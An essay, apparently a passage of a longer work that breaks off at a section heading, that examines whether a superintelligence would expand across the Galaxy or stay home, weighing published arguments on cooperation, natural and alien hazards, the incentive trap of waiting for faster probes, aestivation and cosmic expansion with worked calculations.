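In *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, Daniel Vallstrom (2026) argues that superintelligent AIs would probably cooperate and would have little use for a whole galaxy. He gives the example of a hunter who has killed a large animal and gains little from the last few kilograms of meat, while a neighbour who caught nothing may starve without them. If the hunter shares the meat and the neighbour later returns the favour, both survive. Vallstrom expects cooperation to increase as societies grow richer, because they lose less by giving up a surplus. He thinks evolution would also favour cooperation among AIs, and that a cooperative AI would need a good reason to do anything as disruptive as taking over a galaxy.

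This evolutionary pressure applies to AIs that compete, vary and reproduce, so it would not affect a singleton that has no rivals and makes no copies of itself. Such a mind might still be considerate, perhaps because its designers wanted it to be, but it could be considerate and still use a star that nobody else needs.

The argument from diminishing returns applies to a singleton too. By Vallstrom's strict definition, a benefit has diminishing returns if it eventually grows no faster than any root of the resources spent, even the thousandth root. A logarithmic benefit meets this condition. For example, suppose each tenfold increase in the number of stars a mind controls adds one unit of benefit. Going from one star to ten takes nine more stars, while going from 10 billion to 100 billion takes 90 billion more and adds the same one unit.

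Even so, the benefit never stops growing. In this example, one more star adds about 0.4 units divided by the number of stars already held. A mind that gave up a billionth of a unit for each star would stop at around 400 million stars, which is most of the Galaxy left alone but still a vast expansion beyond the home system. Self-replicating probes would also let it expand using very few of the home system's resources.

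Vallstrom's conclusion also leaves room for AIs to settle thousands of systems, since he expects only that they won't colonise the Galaxy exhaustively. He doesn't think distance is the obstacle, and describes a plan by which probes travelling at 10% of light speed could settle the whole Galaxy from near its centre in about 500,000 years.

Vallstrom bases his claim of diminishing returns largely on studies of human well-being, which rises roughly with the logarithm of income. A superintelligence looking after a fixed number of people might face similar returns, but one calculating pi would not, because twice as many computers could do twice as much calculation. He also suggests that some projects, such as delaying the effects of the universe running down, may not have diminishing returns.

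His example of duplicated effort supports building a few extra sites. If each site has an independent 90% chance of completing a task, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99% with two sites and 99.9% with three. The second site adds nine percentage points and the third adds less than one. A mind that wanted only to be sure of finishing would have good reason to build a second site but little use for a thousandth.

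### Losing the wish to leave

The astrophysicist Sergey Popov argues in the Russian newspaper *Troitsky Variant* that civilisations guided by rational AIs may lose interest in expansion. Ivliev cites the article as "AI rationality as an explanation of the Fermi paradox" (May 2026). In Universe Today's account of the argument, such an AI would reject romance, conquest and prestige as reasons for space travel.

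But a rational agent isn't necessarily indifferent to prestige. By Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, a highly intelligent agent could have prestige as its final goal and pursue it competently. Popov's argument works better if people wanted prestige as a means to something else, because the AI might find an easier way to get that. Even then, an AI with no interest in prestige may want information or matter.

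In his Scientific American article *Social Distancing on a Cosmic Scale*, the Harvard astrophysicist Avi Loeb imagines a more complete withdrawal. He expects the most advanced civilisations to build themselves an "artificial heaven", a sealed habitat that supplies everything they want, and to lose interest in the universe outside. They would find unprocessed nature primitive, dangerous and boring. They would avoid space travel because "space poses uncontrollable threats", and isolation would also protect them from pirates who wanted to steal their technology.

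Loeb's view is the closest of these to waiting for security, though he doesn't say when it would be safe to leave. But he opens his article by describing how technology has made people less vulnerable to disasters and disease. If that progress continues, threats that are uncontrollable now may become manageable, and a civilisation that stayed home only out of fear could then leave.

His examples of danger also concern living bodies: radiation on the way to Mars, and the planet's thin air and weak gravity. A civilisation can avoid all of these by staying in its habitat and sending machines. Sealing itself in completely would add a risk, because it would know less about what was approaching. It also could not hide completely, because it must produce waste, as Loeb accepts. A habitat that used all of the Sun's light would have to give off the same amount of power as heat.

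Boredom is a weak reason never to launch anything, even though a mind that finds the outside world dull isn't making a mistake. Such a mind could leave the watching to a simple machine that doesn't get bored, and have the machine alert it if it finds something that matters.

### Refusing for billions of years

To stay home for good, a superintelligence must never once decide to launch. Suppose the chance that it changes its mind in any one century is one in a million. The chance that it has launched nothing is then about 37% after 100 million years and about 1 in 22,000 after a billion years.

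These odds are worse if many minds share the home system. With a thousand independent communities, each having the same one-in-a-million chance of launching per century and none able to stop the others, the first launch would come after about 100,000 years on average. Readers of the forum post on light lag objected that one dissenting community would be enough. *Why don't we see robotic civilizations rapidly expanding across the universe?* (Williams, 2023) describes a similar argument Geoffrey Landis made in 1993, that civilisations would have no "uniformity of motive", so some would travel while others stayed at home.

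The forum post predicts that very fast minds would split into separate cultures and that a singleton would be unlikely among them, which makes this problem worse for its own conclusion. That may be too pessimistic about the singleton. Ideas could diverge within seconds, but a community would still need hours or days to build a probe, and a warning can reach the other side of the Earth in less than a tenth of a second. A central authority might therefore be able to stop every launch even if it couldn't keep everyone thinking alike. But it would have to do so without a single failure for as long as anybody in the home system wanted to leave.

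## Which dangers waiting reduces and which spreading reduces

An authority that stopped every launch would keep everything it valued around a single star. How risky that is depends on how far the dangers reach. Copies at distant sites protect against local dangers, which can destroy one site but not those far away. They don't protect against common-cause dangers, which can destroy all the sites together however far apart they are, and they may make such dangers more likely.

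Jordan Stone (2025) sorts dangers by their reach in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, a forum post about human expansion. An asteroid impact can end a civilisation confined to one planet, and a nearby supernova can end one that occupies a few neighbouring systems. Stone thinks spreading through the Galaxy would in time protect against both, but not against self-replicating weapons or a collapse of the vacuum. Stone also argues that if hundreds of thousands of settlements act independently, one will almost certainly trigger such a catastrophe eventually.

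Although Stone writes about humans, a superintelligence could sort its dangers in the same way.

| Danger | More capability at home | Distance between sites | Launching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural events | Helps against most | Helps if the sites are far enough apart | Hardly matters |
| Accidents and rivals at home | Brings better checks but more powerful machines | Helps unless the sites share a flaw | Can spread the flaw |
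| A stronger alien civilisation | Helps if technology has a ceiling | Helps if the enemy can't find every site | May reveal the home system |
| Hostile probes | Helps | Gives more warning | May provoke or create them |
| Harmful messages | Helps | Helps little | Adds ways for them to spread |
| Colonies whose goals drift | Helps with copying goals | Makes supervision harder | Creates the danger |
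| Decay of the vacuum | Could prevent it or cause it | Helps only between very distant galaxies | Adds places where it could start |

### Natural events

In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, Ćirković (2018) gives natural disasters as a reason to settle space. He is replying to Phil Torres, who argues that settlers would evolve into many species in perpetual conflict. Ćirković says the traditional estimate of the chance that an asteroid impact ends humanity is about one in 100 million per year. At that rate, a civilisation with no defence would have a 1% chance of being destroyed within a million years and a 63% chance within 100 million. But a superintelligence that controlled its home system could remove most of this risk without leaving, by pushing asteroids aside.

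Ćirković's harder example is an old neutron star or black hole on a collision course with the Solar System. It would be difficult to see and far too heavy to deflect, and he thinks that only settling space could protect against it. A superintelligence might still have time to get out of the way, because such an object moving at 100 kilometres a second takes about 3,000 years to cover one light-year. The superintelligence would need working ships and good telescopes when it saw the object coming, but not a colony already in place.

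A distant copy protects against an event only if the event doesn't reach both sites. A supernova that irradiated several neighbouring systems could damage both the home system and a copy at Proxima Centauri. Launching a probe doesn't make such events more common, and they are rare enough that a superintelligence could wait a long time before building a distant copy.

### Accidents and rivals at home

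Accidents in the home system become more dangerous as its capabilities grow. Stone mentions misdirected energy beams and failed attempts to extract material from a star. If a millionth of the power from Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm of solar collectors struck the Earth, the planet would receive about 700 times as much energy as it does from sunlight.

A distant copy would survive such an accident, but it might later make the same mistake if it had the same faulty design. To protect against this, a superintelligence would have to find its flaws before copying itself, which is a reason to spend some time testing at home.

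A rival that took over the home system would also take over the launchers and could use them to chase earlier probes. If a probe had left 100 years earlier at 10% of light speed, it would be 10 light-years away, and a pursuer at 80% of light speed would catch it in about 14 years. The copy on board would therefore need to hide or defend itself.

Stone points out that a civilisation could send faster ships after early, slow settlers and persuade them to join a shared system of government. The superintelligence could use the same method to correct its own mistakes. An early probe travelling at 10% of light speed is therefore easier to bring back under control than a later one at 99%, provided it hasn't built strong defences in the meantime.

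### The dark forest

A superintelligence might also fear older civilisations. In Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest*, civilisations are like armed hunters in a forest, each hiding and shooting any other it finds. Naudé (2023), in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, bases the argument for this behaviour on the premises that no civilisation can be sure of another's intentions and that a weak one may suddenly become much stronger. Even a harmless neighbour is therefore a possible threat.

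Naudé illustrates the argument with a simple game. Earth chooses whether to broadcast a signal, and an alien civilisation that hears it can reply, stay silent or strike. The alien civilisation gains only by striking, because that destroys a possible future enemy. It therefore strikes, and Earth does best to keep quiet.

This conclusion follows from the payoffs. In the game, a strike always succeeds, has no witnesses and doesn't reduce the attacker's payoff. Naudé mentions that a strike might reveal the attacker's location, but leaves that risk out of the payoffs. If destroying the Earth were worth 0.1 to an attacker and losing its own civilisation were worth −1, the attacker would do better not to strike once the chance of fatal retaliation exceeded 10%.

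*First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026) is about witnesses. In ten of the 16 earlier treatments Dam examined, everyone knows who the players are. Dam instead assumes that nobody can be sure they have found every nearby civilisation, and that a hidden one may attack or help.

In one example, a civilisation has found a neighbour that is sure to keep attacking it, and each attack has a 99% chance of success. Over three periods, the civilisation can expect to survive 2.63 periods if it strikes first and 1.91 if it does nothing. But striking first is certain to be better only if a hidden party has at most a 44.5% chance of acting. Above that, the better choice depends on what the hidden party would do. If the civilisation looks 200 periods beyond the first instead of two, the limit falls to 3.9%.

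Dam's results weaken the claim that an older civilisation must attack whatever it finds, since it might have neighbours of its own to worry about. But they aren't a reason to choose peace, because without further assumptions the limit is also below one half for cooperating and for doing nothing.

Astronomers' failure to find other civilisations doesn't show that the hunters exist, either. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) points out that such explanations work only if nearly every civilisation behaves in the same way. If 1% of a large number of civilisations didn't hide, astronomers might still expect to see some of them.

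Even if the hunters exist, waiting near home doesn't necessarily hide a superintelligence from them. Dam argues that any capability takes up space and can't be absolutely cold, so others can in principle detect it. This is the main objection to developing the home system in secret. A swarm at the Earth's distance from the Sun that absorbed all the Sun's light would glow in the infrared at about 120°C. If its outer surface were 100 times farther out, that surface would cool to about -234°C, but the swarm would still give off as much power as the Sun. The superintelligence could point the heat away from one suspected observer, but not from observers on every side.

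A superintelligence that wanted to stay hidden would therefore have to leave most of its star's energy unused, which would limit how capable it could become. Launching a small probe might even be safer than developing the home system. One of Ivliev's 10-kilogram probes, travelling at 10% of light speed, carries about as much energy as the full swarm would emit in a hundred-billionth of a second. But an observer in line with the launch beam, or close to the probe when it braked, might notice it.

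Hiding may also come too late. The Earth's air has contained oxygen for more than two billion years, and a distant civilisation with large telescopes could have detected it long before humans built radios.

Fear of aliens can also be a reason to expand. Naudé quotes James Miller and D. Felton, who argue that a peaceful species might colonise its neighbourhood in self-defence, because a hostile one could otherwise take the resources and overpower it. After expansion, an enemy would have to find every site, but each gives off heat and may receive messages that the enemy could trace. Whether expansion makes the superintelligence safer depends on whether the enemy already knows its location. If the enemy does, hiding no longer protects the home system, and more resources may be the better defence.

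### Hostile probes

An older civilisation might attack before it had found a rival. Reiss and Feng describe the Berserker hypothesis, in which a civilisation sends out probes to destroy potential enemies. Distance gives limited protection against probes that copy themselves, because they can eventually visit every site. Stone quotes the novelist Charlie Stross's point that a single civilisation would have to launch only one such probe. Stone guesses there is a 75% chance that self-replicating machines could end a galactic civilisation.

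Ćirković considers weapons able to destroy a galaxy unreasonable speculation. He calculates that pulling the Milky Way's stars apart would take about 6 × 10^50 joules, which is more than 3,000 stars like the Sun would release if converted entirely into energy. The process would also take tens or hundreds of millions of years. But hostile probes could instead attack one settlement at a time, using energy and material they collected on the way.

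Attackers would still have to travel, and the light from their first attack would arrive before they did. If they moved at 80% of light speed, a site 1,000 light-years away would see the attack 250 years before they arrived. At 99% of light speed, it would see the attack ten years before. Distance therefore helps a site that can build defences in that time, which most small outposts couldn't do.

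A weapon that moves at light speed gives no warning, but it can miss. Reiss and Feng point out that a ship can protect itself by following an unpredictable path. The same tactic should work for a home system made of many small machines. An attacker ten light-years away sees a machine where it was ten years ago, and its beam takes another ten years to arrive. If the machine changes its speed by one metre a second during those twenty years, it can end up more than 600,000 kilometres from where the attacker expected it. A planet can't dodge like this, so turning planets into separate machines would make the home system harder to hit.

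Waiting helps more against hostile self-replicating probes than against most other dangers, because the superintelligence can watch its whole system and destroy a probe before it has made many copies. Launching probes could also create the danger, since copying errors might turn the superintelligence's own probes hostile. The former diplomat Michael Michaud reports Newman and Sagan's argument that wise civilisations would never build self-reproducing probes because the probes would endanger their builders. A reader of his essay replied that a colony is also a kind of self-reproducing machine, since it can found more colonies. Banning self-replicating probes would therefore not remove the danger if the superintelligence settled other stars by other means.

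### Harmful messages

An enemy might attack by sending only a message. Naudé describes a "killer code" that infects a civilisation's computers when it downloads the message, and instructions for a device that is secretly a bomb. A more capable superintelligence should be better at examining such messages safely. For example, it could read them on a computer connected to nothing else, or refuse to build anything it didn't understand.

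Distance gives little protection against harmful messages, because one broadcast can reach many sites and may infect all of them if they run the same software. Infected sites may also infect others. The superintelligence could protect some sites by having them ignore all signals, but they would then ignore its orders too, and any site that still accepts orders might obey a forged one.

### Colonies that stop obeying

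*Would the need for control limit a superintelligent rational agent's expansion*, a question on a forum for speculative science, makes the control argument using a superintelligence, called "the Ruler", that controls its home civilisation. The farther away its operations are, the more the agents running them have to decide for themselves, so those agents need to be intelligent. Making them less intelligent than the Ruler isn't enough to keep it safe, because even human-level agents might be able to build another superintelligence. Expansion may therefore create the rivals the Ruler hoped to guard against.

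An enemy could also jam the Ruler's signals, leaving a colony to act alone, and the Ruler might not know whether a reassuring report came from a loyal agent. The author concludes that a rational Ruler would by default stay within the region it can supervise and stop anyone else from leaving. The Ruler might still send probes that carry no intelligent agents.

Michaud raises a similar concern that a single probe's mind might change on a long flight as it connected information in new ways, or because of radiation from collisions with interstellar matter.

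Ćirković replies to Torres that light lag is less of an obstacle for nearby stars. He compares delays of years or decades to the delays in ancient empires, and expects serious effects only when messages take thousands of years or more. The comparison works for long-lived people but not for very fast minds, which could change their plans many times before an order arrived. Ćirković also expects minds that no longer evolve by natural selection to be more peaceful. Two colonies of such minds could still come into conflict if they wanted the same matter for different purposes.

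A superintelligence might avoid this problem entirely by copying its goals reliably. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* that advanced AI would make it possible to preserve detailed goals perfectly far into the future. They think institutions built from such AI could, with high probability, pursue those goals competently for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

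Storing the goals is the easy part. Suppose a description of them takes up a trillion bits, and each bit has a one-in-a-million chance of changing in a year. If a colony keeps nine copies and corrects every bit by majority vote once a year, an error survives only if the same bit changes in at least five copies within a year. If the copies fail independently, the chance of an uncorrected error in a billion years is about one in 8 million.

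The colony also has to understand and follow the goals in situations that nobody foresaw. Two colonies with identical goals may disagree about the facts, because each has seen things the other won't hear about for years. Some goals also mean different things for different copies. If each copy wants to preserve the machine it runs on, two copies want to protect different machines and may fight over the material to do it. Copies that want to calculate as many decimals of pi as possible have less reason to fight, since it doesn't matter which of them does it.

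Reliable copying also spreads any flaw in the original. If there is a 20% chance that the original's goals contain an error that eventually ruins every site, adding sites cannot raise the chance of survival above 80%. Letting the copies differ would reduce the chance that they all fail together but raise the chance that one turns against the rest.

Waiting at home helps if the superintelligence uses the time to test whether copies of itself stay loyal. It could start by isolating copies within the home system for long periods and comparing what they do. These tests wouldn't reproduce everything a colony might encounter, but the superintelligence could correct or stop a copy that went wrong.

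### Decay of the vacuum

Some physicists suspect that empty space is metastable, which means it could fall into a state of lower energy. If this happened anywhere, a bubble of the new state would spread at almost the speed of light and destroy all matter in its path.

Vacuum decay is very unlikely to happen naturally. *State-of-the-Art Calculation of the Decay Rate of Electroweak Vacuum in Standard Model* (2017) finds that the expected number of decays in a region the size of the observable universe, over the universe's present age, is far below one. Scientific American's *The Quantum Bubble That Could Destroy the Universe* also calls it extremely unlikely, though some recent estimates are slightly higher than earlier ones.

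Experts disagree much more about whether advanced technology could cause vacuum decay. *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay* (2025) reports a survey of 20 physics experts. On average, they gave a 45.6% probability that the vacuum is metastable and, if so, an 18.8% chance that arbitrarily advanced technology could trigger its decay. Multiplying these averages gives about a 9% chance that such technology could trigger decay, but the experts were widely split on metastability. According to *Vacuum Decay*, a summary of the same survey, their answers to that question fell into three equal groups, at 0 to 10%, 50%, and 70 to 95%.

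The forum post *Destroying the universe* estimates a 25% chance that someone could trigger vacuum decay deliberately, but considers this very unlikely with the resources of a single solar system. Ćirković regards the metastability of the vacuum as pure speculation until physicists have a more complete theory. These are opinions about unfinished physics, so a superintelligence could probably reduce the uncertainty a great deal by studying the theory at home. It would have to be careful with experiments, since one might trigger the decay.

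Colonies in the same galaxy offer no protection from a bubble expanding at light speed. The bubble would take 100 years to catch a probe that had a lead of one light-year and was travelling at 99% of light speed. Distance can help over much longer periods because space is expanding. A reader of *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* commented that in 100 to 150 billion years, the Milky Way and its neighbours will have lost all contact with the rest of the universe. A bubble that started here after that could never reach colonies in more distant galaxies.

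Until then, every independent colony with enough energy is another place where someone might cause the decay, by accident or on purpose. *Destroying the universe* therefore warns against allowing settlers to do whatever they like. Staying home avoids creating those settlers, but it doesn't stop an alien civilisation from causing the decay elsewhere.

### Adding up the hazards

A simple model with invented numbers shows how local and common-cause dangers combine. The cumulative hazard, H, is the risk summed over the whole period that matters to the superintelligence, and the chance of surviving is e^-H. With a local hazard of 0.5, a single site has a 0.61 chance of surviving. If three sites face the same hazard independently, the chance that at least one survives is 1 - (1 - 0.61)^3, or about 0.94.

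Suppose there is also a common-cause hazard of 0.3, whether or not the superintelligence expands. The probability that all the sites escape it is 0.74, so the chances of survival fall to 0.45 with one site and 0.70 with three. Expansion still improves the chances by the same factor, because the common danger reduces both by the same proportion.

| Sites | Chance that at least one survives local dangers | With a common-cause hazard of 0.3 | Extra common-cause hazard that cancels the advantage |
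|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.45 | None |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| 10 | More than 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.50 |

The last column covers dangers that expansion creates, such as a rebellious colony that attacks all the others. If building three sites adds a common-cause hazard of more than about 0.44, the superintelligence has a better chance with one site. This threshold never exceeds 0.5, however many sites it builds, because spreading can at most remove the original local hazard.

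The first few sites provide most of the benefit of spreading, but the risk may keep growing with each new one. If each extra site adds 0.05 to the common-cause hazard, meaning the hazard of losing every site at once, three sites give the best chance of survival. With 100 sites, the added hazard would be 4.95, and the chance that any site survived would be less than 1%.

This is close to Stone's argument that a galaxy of independent settlements would almost certainly destroy itself. But a catastrophe becomes almost certain over time only if the yearly risk stays high enough. If the risk were 1% in the first century and halved in every century after that, the total risk would never exceed about 2%. Each extra site also doesn't have to add the same risk. If all the sites reliably ran the same well-tested program, most of the risk would come from the program itself and depend little on the number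 of copies.

Rebuilding makes spreading more valuable, but the model leaves it out. Stone agrees with a reader that backups make local damage temporary as long as enough matter remains to restore what was lost. The model also counts survival at any site as a success. A superintelligence that cared only about its home planet would gain nothing from a copy that survived elsewhere, unless the copy could help defend or rebuild the planet.

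### What unknown dangers do to the sum

Stone suspects that the post's list of dangers to a galactic civilisation covers less than half of those that exist. A superintelligence would know of far more, but might still miss some. The dangers it missed could just as well lie at home, in an undiscovered flaw in its own design or an unexpected change in its star, though people who argue for waiting often treat such dangers as if they all lay outside the home system.

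Suppose unknown dangers add a hazard of 0.2 to the model with a local hazard of 0.5 and no other common-cause danger. Their effect depends on where they are.

| Unknown hazard of 0.2 | One site survives | At least one of three survives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| Separate dangers at each site | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| One danger that threatens all sites in any case | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| One danger that only expansion sets off | 0.61 | 0.77 |

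If the unknown dangers are local, they strengthen the case for spreading, and the added risk from expansion could rise from 0.44 to about 0.56 before staying at one site became the better choice. Dangers that threaten every site whatever the superintelligence does don't affect the comparison. Only dangers that expansion sets off weaken the case for spreading, and in this example they would have to be more than twice as large to make staying home the better choice.

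Unknown dangers also affect the value of more preparation. Preparing longer might make the superintelligence intelligent enough to find a flaw in its own design, but every extra year at home exposes it to that flaw for longer. It may also need to send out a scout to discover dangers it can't detect from home. Unknown dangers justify staying home only if the superintelligence has some reason to think that leaving would trigger them.

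## What delay gains and what it costs

A superintelligence that stays home to become safer will also learn to build faster probes, so a probe that leaves later may arrive earlier. The superintelligence may also get more computation out of the same fuel if it waits for the universe to cool. But while it waits, distant galaxies move out of reach, and someone else may take the nearer stars.

### When a later ship arrives first

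In A. E. van Vogt's story *Far Centaurus* (1944), travellers spend 500 years flying to Alpha Centauri and find people living there who left later in faster ships. Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, calls this problem an incentive trap. As long as travellers expect faster ships, they have a reason to put off leaving, and if that expectation never ends, nobody leaves. Kennedy showed that if speed grows steadily, one departure date leads to an earlier arrival than any other, so the reason to wait eventually runs out.

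Suppose the best speed available at home is v today and grows at a constant rate g. A probe that leaves after t years to cover a distance D will arrive this many years from now:

t + (D/v) × e^(-gt)

The first term is the wait and the second is the trip. Another year at home adds one year to the wait and shortens the trip by a fraction g. If the trip would take more than 1/g years, it shortens by more than a year, so waiting brings the arrival forward; below 1/g years, waiting delays it. The best time to leave is therefore when the trip would take 1/g years. The distance affects how long the superintelligence waits, but not how long the trip then takes.

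Kennedy's example is Barnard's Star, about 6 light-years away. Centauri Dreams' account of his paper starts with a probe that travels at 150 kilometres a second and would take 12,000 years to get there. If speed grows by 1.4% a year (g = 0.014), 1/g is about 71 years.

| Years of waiting | Length of trip (years) | Arrival (years from now) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| 200 | 730 | 930 |
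| 300 | 180 | 480 |
| 366 | 71 | 437 |
| 450 | 22 | 472 |
| 600 | 2.7 | 603 |

The probe that leaves after 366 years travels at 8.4% of light speed. It overtakes every slower probe still on its way, and no later one catches it. The last row is impossible, because covering 6 light-years in 2.7 years would require travelling faster than light.

Kennedy's own answer is different. Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) quotes him as finding that, with growth of 1.4% a year, the best plan is to leave in about 635 years and travel for 145. Those figures fit a speed that doubles every 100 years, or grows by about 0.7% a year, rather than one that grows by 1.4%. Centauri Dreams quotes a passage that uses this slower rate. The two rates agree if the 1.4% refers to the energy available for a launch, because speed rises with the square root of energy.

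Heller (2017), in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, finds much faster historical growth in travel speed. The first steam locomotive moved at about one metre a second in 1804, and Voyager 1 was leaving the Solar System at 17 kilometres a second in 2015. Speed therefore grew by 4.72% a year, doubling every 15 years. At this rate, waiting gains nothing once a trip takes less than about 22 years. Heller does not claim that the growth will continue.

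Growth in probe speed can't continue near light speed, so Heller also works out a version in which the growth is in kinetic energy instead. For a trip to Alpha Centauri that would take 100 years with today's best probe, this reduces the best wait before launch only slightly, from 33.1 years to 32.8. The probe then leaves at 19.6% of light speed.

The closer a probe already is to light speed, the less time a better engine can save. At half of light speed, a trip to Proxima Centauri takes about 8.5 years, and a better engine can save at most half of that. At 99% of light speed, it can save at most about two weeks. Small improvements save much more time over longer distances. If space were not expanding, raising a probe's speed from 99% to 99.1% of light speed would save about a million years on the way to a galaxy a billion light-years away. A superintelligence bound for other galaxies could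 therefore spend far longer improving its engines than one bound for Proxima Centauri.

### Progress during the wait and the flight

Kennedy's calculation assumes that ships would keep improving even if nobody launched any. A reader of Centauri Dreams compared waiting to launch with waiting to buy a computer. If everyone held out for next year's faster machine, nobody would buy the current one, and the faster machine would never appear. Another reader argued that the best long-duration test of an interstellar engine is a flight into interstellar space. A superintelligence that wants better probes may therefore have to launch some imperfect ones first.

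A superintelligence might also improve its engines much faster than people would. If speed doubled every year, 1/g would be about a year and a half, which is less time than light takes to reach any star but the Sun. The superintelligence should then wait until its probes come close to light speed. But starting from 150 kilometres a second, that takes only 11 doublings, or 11 years. Slower progress would take longer to reach that limit, but even at Kennedy's rate the wait would last only centuries.

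Kennedy (2013) also assumes that travellers' technology stays the same after they leave, while their resources steadily shrink. This is reasonable for a sealed ship but not for a machine that can copy and rebuild itself along the way. Suppose an inert probe leaves today for a star 100 light-years away at 1% of light speed, arriving in 10,000 years. A self-replicating probe leaves 1,000 years later at the same speed and stops at a star 10 light-years along the route. It spends 500 years there building a launcher from plans transmitted from home, then sends copies of itself the remaining 90 light-years at 10% of light speed. They arrive 3,400 years from now, 6,600 years before the inert probe.

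If the self-replicating probe left today, its copies would arrive in 2,400 years. The risk of being overtaken is therefore a reason to wait until probes can copy themselves, but only a weak reason to wait for the best possible engine.

Being overtaken matters less to a singleton than to the competing groups Kennedy considers, among which only the first to arrive can count on benefiting. A singleton owns both the slow ship and the fast one, so it loses only the resources it used on the slow one.

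### Saving energy for a colder universe

A much longer wait might be worthwhile if the superintelligence cared about the total amount of computing it could ever do. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) proposes that advanced civilisations may be aestivating, or sleeping through a period that is too hot for them. The idea is meant to resolve the Fermi paradox, but it also applies to a superintelligence planning its own future.

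Their argument starts from Landauer's limit, the minimum heat released by erasing a bit, which is proportional to temperature. A computer has to get rid of this heat, and they say it does so most efficiently by releasing it into the coldest surroundings available. In the far future, that will be the background radiation left over from the Big Bang, which is now about 3 degrees above absolute zero and cools as space expands.

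The cooling has a limit, because an expanding universe like ours has a faint radiation of its own at about 2.7 × 10^-30 kelvin. The background will fall below that temperature in about 1.4 trillion years. A joule of energy would then erase about 10^30 times as many bits as it does now. On these figures, converting the Earth's mass into energy at that point would power about a hundred times as many erasures as converting the mass of the whole observable universe today.

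Sandberg and colleagues accept that the practical gain would be smaller, partly because a computer warms itself as it works. Also, below about 10^-8 kelvin, most errors in its memory would come from quantum effects, which further cooling doesn't reduce. The cosmic background radiation will reach that temperature in around 270 billion years, when a joule would erase roughly 300 million times as many bits as today.

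Even the full gain builds up very slowly. A factor of 10^30 over 1.4 trillion years is one doubling every 14 billion years, so waiting a million years would increase the amount of computing by only about 0.005%. If the superintelligence also had more than about a one-in-20-billion chance each year of losing its stored energy, that risk would cancel the entire gain.

### Why the cold may not be worth waiting for

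Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) argue in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* that a civilisation could do most of this computing now without losing anything later.

Energy never disappears, but matter has only limited room for more disorder. Bennett and colleagues call this room negentropy, the difference between how disordered a system is and how disordered it could become with the same energy. To erase a bit, a computer must move one bit of disorder from its memory into something else. This uses up one bit of negentropy, whatever the temperature of the surroundings.

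If the computer can release disorder only into the background radiation, the radiation's temperature determines, through Landauer's limit, how much energy an erasure takes. The computer can then do more computation with the same energy by waiting for the radiation to cool. Bennett and colleagues build a simple model with this restriction and get the same result as Sandberg and colleagues. But the model needs a very unusual fuel store that can supply a huge amount of work yet absorb almost no disorder, and the real universe is full of matter that can absorb a lot of disorder.

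For example, suppose two blocks of material each need 1,000 joules to warm by one degree. One is at 400 degrees above absolute zero and the other at 100. An ideal engine running on the temperature difference could move disorder from a computer's memory into the colder block until both blocks reached 250 degrees, erasing about 4.7 × 10^25 bits. The total is the same whether the sky is at 3 degrees or at 10^-30, because the engine releases no heat into the sky.

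Using the blocks today therefore doesn't reduce what the civilisation can gain later by waiting. Waiting helps only after everything it controls has reached a single temperature. The only remaining difference is then between its matter and the cooling sky, and the civilisation gets more from that difference by letting it grow. If it used each tiny difference as soon as it appeared, it would get almost nothing.

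Even at that point, Bennett and colleagues argue, the civilisation could continue without waiting. It could build a large box, trap some of the background radiation in it and use it as another place to put disorder. It could repeat this for as long as it found matter for more boxes. They conclude that it has no reason to aestivate until it has taken control of all the matter within reach and used it up.

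Bennett and colleagues' objection is convincing on the thermodynamics, and Sandberg confirmed to them that they had summarised the original argument fairly. But both sides rely on simple models, and Bennett and colleagues warn that a finite region may contain too little background radiation for either conclusion to hold.

The two sides disagree about when to use resources, but neither recommends leaving them unclaimed. Sandberg and colleagues expect a civilisation to expand until it has access to enough raw material, then go quiet. It would leave machines to guard its territory, which might also stop anyone else from launching self-replicating probes. In a note, they say some civilisations might be content to wait at home, but they call this risky because others may be expanding. Bennett and colleagues think the cooling sky gives a civilisation an extra reason to control as much matter as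 possible.

### Galaxies that slip out of reach

Claiming resources early matters because some are moving out of reach. The expansion of space carries distant galaxies away from us, and each year some pass the point where even a probe travelling at light speed could no longer catch them. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord 2021) calls the region we can still influence the affectable universe. It contains about 20 billion galaxies.

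Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, estimates that each year of delay loses about one part in 5 billion of the reachable universe, or around four galaxies. He argues that the proportion matters more than the number of galaxies in deciding whether to hurry. At that rate, a delay of 1,000 years would lose one part in 5 million, a million years would lose 0.02%, and about 100 million years would lose 2%.

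A superintelligence interested only in our own Galaxy loses nothing to cosmic expansion by waiting, because gravity holds the Milky Way together. It does lose the energy that stars radiate while it waits. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that a typical star radiates away only about 0.07% of its mass over its lifetime, so an agent that could turn any kind of matter into energy would lose very little. An agent that relied on fusion would lose fuel as the stars burned it. A star like the Sun has enough fuel for about 10 billion years, so each year of delay would use up roughly one part in 10 billion.

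Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) compares losses of this kind with the risk of losing everything. Bostrom estimates that every second of delay in settling our part of the universe prevents an enormous number of possible future lives. He still argues that a utilitarian, who wants as much total well-being as possible, should put reducing existential risk (the risk of permanently losing almost everything the future could contain) ahead of speed. Because galaxies last for billions of years, reducing that risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

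If the resources will last a billion years, a delay of 10 million years loses 1% of them. By Ord's figure for receding galaxies, losing 1% takes about 50 million years. At that rate, even a one-in-a-million improvement in the chance of success would justify a delay of 5,000 years.

Bostrom's comparison shows how much delay a given reduction in risk is worth, but not whether delay reduces the risk. If the superintelligence waited 10 million years and was no safer at the end, it would have lost 1% for nothing. The comparison also holds only if no one else takes the galaxies in the meantime.

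### Racing for unclaimed stars

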